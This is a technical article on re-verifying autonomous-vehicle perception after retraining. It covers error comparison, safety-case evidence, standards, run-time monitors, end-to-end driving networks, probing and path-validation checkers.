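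Engineers begin by repeating the perception tests for each condition, such as night, rain and distance. They need new recordings of the failure that prompted the retraining, because the original ones are now in the training data. A model that recognises the 40 ramp signs it was trained on may still miss a new one. Engineers should also check whether the confidence scores have shifted relative to the planner's threshold.

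Next, they compare the two models' errors case by case. In the earlier test of PointPillars, the detector missed the car ahead in about 77 of 1,479 nominal frames. Suppose a retrained version misses it in 89. Treated as two separate tests, these results are 5.2 and 6.0 per cent, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in three. But suppose the new version missed 20 cars that the old one found, and found only 8 that the old one missed. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. (Both calculations treat the frames as independent. With many frames from the same drive, engineers should compare whole drives instead.)

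The difference matters for safety because, with the same 99 per cent confidence margin, the upper limit on the miss rate would rise from 0.067 to about 0.076, and the chance of 14 misses in 55 frames would be about four times as high. Comparing case by case also gives engineers 20 frames to examine. Some may be mislabelled, and others may belong to one long gap in detection.

The third step is to refit the perception error model by replaying the recordings through the new perception model. Suppose the old model missed a car in 5 per cent of frames and, after a miss, missed it again 81 per cent of the time. The retrained model misses it in 4 per cent of frames but, after a miss, misses it again 90 per cent of the time. The chance of missing the car in all of ten given consecutive frames rises from about 1 in 130 to about 1 in 65, although the average miss rate has fallen.

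Engineers then rerun the planner in simulation with the refitted error model. They should count unnecessary braking as well as collisions, because retraining may have reduced one and increased the other. They can also replay any sequences of perception errors that caused crashes in earlier searches. If they retune the planner, they must test those changes too.

The last step is to run the real perception software and planner together on a selected set of tests. Good candidates are past incidents, scenes where a negative flip changed the vehicle's plan, and situations that depend on several components at once. The set should also include some randomly chosen drives, since engineers may not foresee an interaction like the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall. Silent running can help because engineers can run the old and new models on the same live data and look for disagreements before anyone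 has labelled the data.

If any of these tests leads the developers to retrain again, the new weights have to go through the sequence from the beginning.

### Which evidence survives

Salay and colleagues designed ISCaP so that only the limits on per-frame miss rates depend directly on the perception model. After retraining, engineers measure these limits again and use them to recalculate the limits higher in the argument. They can use the same test sets because retraining does not change the roads. The table applies the same reasoning to the other kinds of evidence.

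| Evidence | After retraining only the perception model |
|---|---|
| Exposure, such as how often the vehicle meets a stopped car | Reuse, unless the vehicle's driving policy changes |
| How often it is dark or raining | Reuse |
| Labelled test recordings | Reuse if nobody has trained on them |
| Number of missed frames that can cause a crash | Reuse if the tracker, planner and brakes are the same |
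| Proof that the planner is safe within stated error limits | Reuse, but check that perception stays within the limits |
| Per-frame miss rates in each condition | Measure again |
| Correlation between sensor channels | Measure again |
| Perception error model | Fit again |
| Road miles without a crash | Weak evidence, because they describe the old version |

Exposure would change, for example, if a vehicle that used to avoid busy roads started using them once its detector improved.

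The list of conditions also needs to be reviewed, even though ISCaP's structure stays the same. A retrained model may have a new weakness, for example on wet roads, that no existing condition isolates. Its misses there would be averaged into the miss rate for nominal scenes, which would hide the weakness.

Software can help engineers find the affected parts of a large safety case. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes methods that follow recorded links between a system and its safety case, including one for machine-learning components. Another of these methods needs people to inspect its results and remove false alarms.

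### Standards and binding rules

Four voluntary documents cover most of this topic. Under ISO 21448 (2022), manufacturers should look for situations in which a system performs inadequately, and keep watching for them after release. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is specific to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, management of its datasets, the argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

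UL 4600 focuses on the safety case, which manufacturers should keep up to date as the vehicle changes. They should also track measurements in use that would reveal a false assumption. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the learned component in more detail. Developers set its safety requirements, justify the data, document the training, verify the model on separate data and then check it in the complete system. The related guidance that Salay and colleagues cite calls for test data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

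None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate or a maximum number of negative flips that an update may introduce. A company that follows all four still has to decide whether 20 new misses are acceptable.

Legal duties come from laws and regulators rather than from standards. The United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 becomes binding only after it enters into force, and only in countries that apply it. In the United States, companies must report safety defects whichever standards they have followed, even if the defect is in an update that passed all of their own tests. State regulators can also restrict a service, as California's did when they barred Waymo from freeways.

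### Detecting unfamiliar inputs on the road

A retest covers only the conditions in the recordings, so a vehicle can also have a run-time monitor that estimates how much each input differs from the training data, or how uncertain the perception model is about it. When this estimate passes a threshold, the vehicle can slow down, stop or rely on another sensor.

The monitor also makes errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the guard on the taxiing aircraft, and their results imply that it rejected only about a third of the images on which the network misjudged the heading, and about a tenth of the rest. Their 2023 experiment covered one network, so other monitors may do much better or worse.

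False alarms are a problem even for a much better monitor. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar frames and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. At ten frames a second, it raises a false alarm about every two seconds, and fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. Engineers could make the vehicle respond only after ten flagged frames in a row, but a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 20 metres in that time.

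A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs also doesn't necessarily flag wrong outputs. The perception model may handle a strange-looking lorry correctly and miss an ordinary pedestrian with high confidence. Negative flips are only weakly linked to uncertainty, so a monitor would probably miss many of the new errors an update introduces. The monitor's threshold also depends on the perception model's scores or features, so engineers have to test the monitor again after each retraining.

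## Can perception be tested separately when one network does everything?

A perception test needs an output to score, usually a list of detected objects. In some newer driving systems the planner does not use that list, and in others the network produces no list unless its developers add one. Engineers can still score any objects the network outputs, but the score is evidence about driving only if the same information determines the path.

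### Three designs

With separate modules, the planner receives only the object list, so a test of the list scores exactly what the planner will use.

In a jointly trained system, perception and planning are still distinct parts, but perception passes the planner learned features, which are long lists of numbers whose meanings engineers did not choose. During training, an algorithm works backwards from the error in the planned path and adjusts the weights of both parts. Perception usually also outputs readable objects that engineers can score, but the planner may rely mostly on the features.

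A single network turns sensor data directly into a path, or into steering and acceleration commands. Unless developers add other outputs, engineers can score only the driving.

The line between end-to-end and modular systems is blurred. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a network, not how many parts it has, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

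Suppose a network has two branches that use the same features, one to detect objects and the other to plan the path. In a test with 100,000 stopped cars, the object branch misses 100 and the path branch fails to brake for 100. If these are the same cars, the object test finds every braking failure. If only 20 are the same, the object branch detects the other 80 cars that the path branch fails to brake for, and the object test counts them as successes. The object branch's miss rate is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, so engineers have to compare the two branches' outputs scene by scene to tell the cases apart.

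### What the developers describe

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained system with three parts. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data to produce objects and learned features. The second, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The third uses the output of both to predict traffic and generate the vehicle's path. A separate validation layer then checks the path. Understanding AI notes that engineers who know which objects are in a scene can check whether the first part found them all. This tests perception, but Waymo's post gives no measure of how much the path depends on those objects rather than on the learned features.

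Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in an October 2025 talk that the company's single network no longer performs explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries. In the transcript, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), he says the network can still report objects, traffic lights and occupied space, which helps with training and debugging. He calls these outputs auxiliary because "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions".

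Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, generates written reasoning and a path together, according to *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026). An earlier Nvidia design, *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), separated the outputs more sharply. It trained perception, prediction and planning side by side on shared features, so none receives another's output.

Mobileye keeps perception and planning separate. In an undated description of its method, it sets separate targets for the average time between failures of each. The target for planning is no failures because, Mobileye argues, a planner that follows the RSS rules will never cause an accident. The company therefore has to measure only perception's failure rate.

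### What joint training gains and what it costs

An object list might record a pedestrian's position and speed but not that he is looking at his phone. Joint training can preserve that detail if using it improves the planned path. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Elluswamy says that the interface between perception and planning loses critical information, and that passing uncertainty through it is hard. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that errors compound from one module to the next, and that developers train each module for a different objective.

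Joint training can also make standard perception scores misleading. *DriveMamba* (2026) reports that enlarging one part of its jointly trained network improved planning but slightly lowered the perception scores. The paper suggests that perception had specialised in what the planner needed, though the two tasks may instead have competed for the network's capacity. In either case, a company choosing between these versions by perception score would have picked the worse planner.

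The drawback is that engineers no longer have a point in the system where they can make a separate claim about perception. The planning part, like any learned planner, also depends on its training data. A written rule that brakes for any object within stopping distance treats a tractor like a car, as long as both are on the object list. A jointly trained planner may have learned to brake for features that cars have and tractors lack, so it might not brake for a tractor even if the network correctly reports one. Testing for this requires scenes in which a tractor blocks the road, which are much rarer than scenes with a tractor somewhere in view.

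### How much data does each design need?

Two Mobileye executives, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), make this rarity central to their case for engineered systems. In *Autonomous decisions*, they divide a learned system's error into a part that comes from limits on what the system can represent and a part that comes from learning from a limited sample of the world. An object list increases the first part because it leaves things out, and reduces the second because the planner has fewer irrelevant details to learn from. They claim that each module needs exponentially less data than a single network would. Mobileye sells systems built from such modules, and the post contains no measurement to support the claim.

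In their example, an unusual farm vehicle appears somewhere in view once in 10,000 hours of driving, but directly ahead only once in a million hours. A detector can learn from every sighting, so collecting 100 examples takes a million hours. A network that learns only from the driver's actions needs the vehicle to be in the way, so collecting the same number takes 100 million hours.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that a single network can gain the same advantage if its developers add an output that reports objects and train it on labels. Their argument therefore supports training on labelled objects more than a separate perception module, and Tesla's auxiliary outputs already allow such training.

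They also doubt that collecting failures from a fleet is enough. Suppose 1,000 rare situations each cause one failure per billion hours, or one per million hours together. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would then have one failure a day. To make failures ten times rarer, engineers must fix 900 of the situations, which the post estimates would take about three years. That is too low under these assumptions, because each fix makes the next failure rarer. The expected time is 1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) days, or more than six years. It would take even longer if retraining introduced new errors, as it did in the experiments on negative flips.

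Tesla's strongest reply concerns how much data it has and what a list of objects can't express. Its fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. That is about 4.4 million hours, which would shorten the six years to about 17 months if Tesla noticed every failure. Elluswamy says the company uses automatic triggers to select rare events from this driving. He also argues that programmers can't write down judgements such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, but a network can learn them from people.

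One of his videos shows a Tesla braking at about 4 metres per second squared as a car ahead begins to spin, before that car hits a barrier and bounces back. The response is impressive, but Tesla chose the clip, so it doesn't show how often the network fails.

Waymo has drawn the opposite conclusion. Its vice president of onboard software said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Axios notes that the standards Waymo favours would also protect its lead. Neither Waymo's statements nor Elluswamy's talk includes a comparison of the designs on the same data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cited Waymo as proof that engineered abstractions are good enough for a safe vehicle, but the system Waymo described in 2025 is a precedent for a mixed design.

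### Does the path depend on the reported objects?

Engineers can check whether a separate perception test would be informative by switching off the network's object outputs and seeing how much its planning suffers. *MAP* (2025) did this to an existing end-to-end planner and found that its planning became only marginally worse. The paper suggests that the planner may never have made good use of those outputs. A test of this system's perception modules would therefore have revealed little about the path it planned.

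Weng and colleagues deliberately made planning in PARA-Drive independent of the perception outputs, so they can turn those outputs off while the vehicle is driving. Turning them off nearly triples the speed of the software. *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains a planner without any perception labels, so the planner has no object output to turn off.

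Switching off the object outputs could have little effect on average and still be disastrous in 1 per cent of scenes. Most recorded driving is straight and uneventful, and *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* cites evidence that a planner can do well on standard benchmarks using only its own vehicle's motion. The *MAP* team removed several perception modules from their planner and plan to restore some of them to improve collision avoidance. Engineers should therefore repeat the experiment on scenes where the vehicle must brake for an object.

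Some readable outputs are used to make the decision. The network in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) generates several candidate paths and predicts scores for each, including one for safety. Engineers can check whether paths with high safety scores lead to collisions. This test covers perception and prediction together, so it can't show which one caused a wrong score.

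### Reading the network's internal state

A probe is a small classifier trained to extract a specific fact from a network's internal numbers, without changing the network. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, researchers divided the area around the vehicle into 64 cells and trained probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They also trained the same kind of probe on the raw inputs, to distinguish information the network had computed from information that was already easy to extract from the inputs.

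The networks contained useful predictions about surrounding traffic, and larger training sets helped them ignore distant vehicles. But in near-collisions, the information about the dangerous vehicle often appeared too late. The networks also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, even though an emptier road should be easier to drive on. This suggests they had partly learned to rely on irrelevant traffic.

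A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the planner may not use it. The researchers altered the internal numbers so that a wrong prediction about another vehicle became correct, and the planned path moved towards a safer one. This is better evidence of a causal link than the probe alone. However, they read the new path with a second probe, so the result does not show how the vehicle would have driven. These networks also received the positions of other vehicles directly instead of camera images, so the experiment tested prediction and planning without perception errors.

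Probes depend on data too. Engineers have to train them on labelled scenes and fit them again for each new version of the network.

### Written explanations

Comparing a network's verbal description of the scene with the recording seems to be an easier test of perception, but the description may not reflect the information the network uses to drive. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls such explanations merely "declarative" when they are not tied to the driving system's intermediate outputs. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to the camera images altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its written reasons stayed the same.

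Jain and colleagues measured how written facts affected a planner whose weights they kept fixed. The planner proposes 32 paths and chooses one. A separate vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, listed facts such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. Learned components received these facts as an extra input, and a written rule called the fact check rejected any path that contradicted them. The table gives scores out of 100 on a difficult set of NAVSIM scenes.

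| How the facts were used | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Input to a network that chooses again among the paths | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| Input to a retrained version of the planner's scoring part | 39.4 | 40.8 |
| Fact check, with the model's facts | 43.6 | 41.2 |
| Fact check, with exact facts from maps and labels | 45.6 | 41.2 |

Removing the facts changed which path the first network chose in more than a third of frames. However, the facts did not improve the path, and the chosen path agreed with them in only about half of the frames. Both learned components scored below the original planner even without the facts, so a better design might have used the facts well.

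The fact check did better, but part of its gain may have come from changing the path. The team compared it with a control that switched to the next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The fact check beat this control by 2.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.1 to 4.2. With exact facts, the check beat the equivalent control by 3.6 points, and the interval excluded zero. Accurate facts therefore seem to help, but it is still uncertain whether this model's facts do.

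### A second channel that checks the path

A fact check can veto a path, so its output affects the decision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a validation layer with the same role. The layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that risks a collision.

This brings back a separate perception claim, but for the checker instead of the driving network, and the claim can be narrower. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop comfortably, but only about 29 metres if the checker brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, or 39 with half a second's delay. Engineers could therefore concentrate the checker's tests on nearby objects, which are easier to detect.

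The checker must detect the objects that the driving network has failed to act on. A low overall miss rate does not show that it can, because the checker and the network may fail on the same cars, as Mobileye's two sensor channels may. Suppose the network fails to brake for 1 stopped car in 10,000. Engineers would need about 300 of these failures to show with 95 per cent confidence that the checker misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those cars. Collecting that many would take about 3 million encounters with stopped cars, unless engineers can provoke realistic failures in simulation.

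Such an overlap would be more likely if the network and the checker shared perception. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but in its 2025 post it also says that the objects reported by the main model help make validation possible. It doesn't specify in either post whether the layer has its own perception. If the layer relies on the main model's objects, it can catch a bad plan around a detected car but not a plan that would hit a car the main model missed.

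A checker's perception also has an error rate that depends on its data. The vision-language model of Jain and colleagues missed about a third of red lights in real images, and a missed light triggers no veto. After further training, its estimate of free distance was within 2 metres of the true value in about nine in ten groups of common scenes, but in only about half of the groups of rare scenes. The fact check also misses any hazard that is not on its list of facts.

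The fact check also produced false vetoes. It changed the path in 1,221 frames, but the simulator confirmed that the rejected path broke the relevant rule in only 40 per cent of them. When the team added a limit based on free distance to a stronger version of the planner, the score on ordinary scenes fell from 90.2 to 88.2, mainly because the limit shortened paths that were already safe. An engineer can trace each of these interventions to a particular fact and compare that fact with the recording, which is impossible when a learned planner takes the facts as one input among many.
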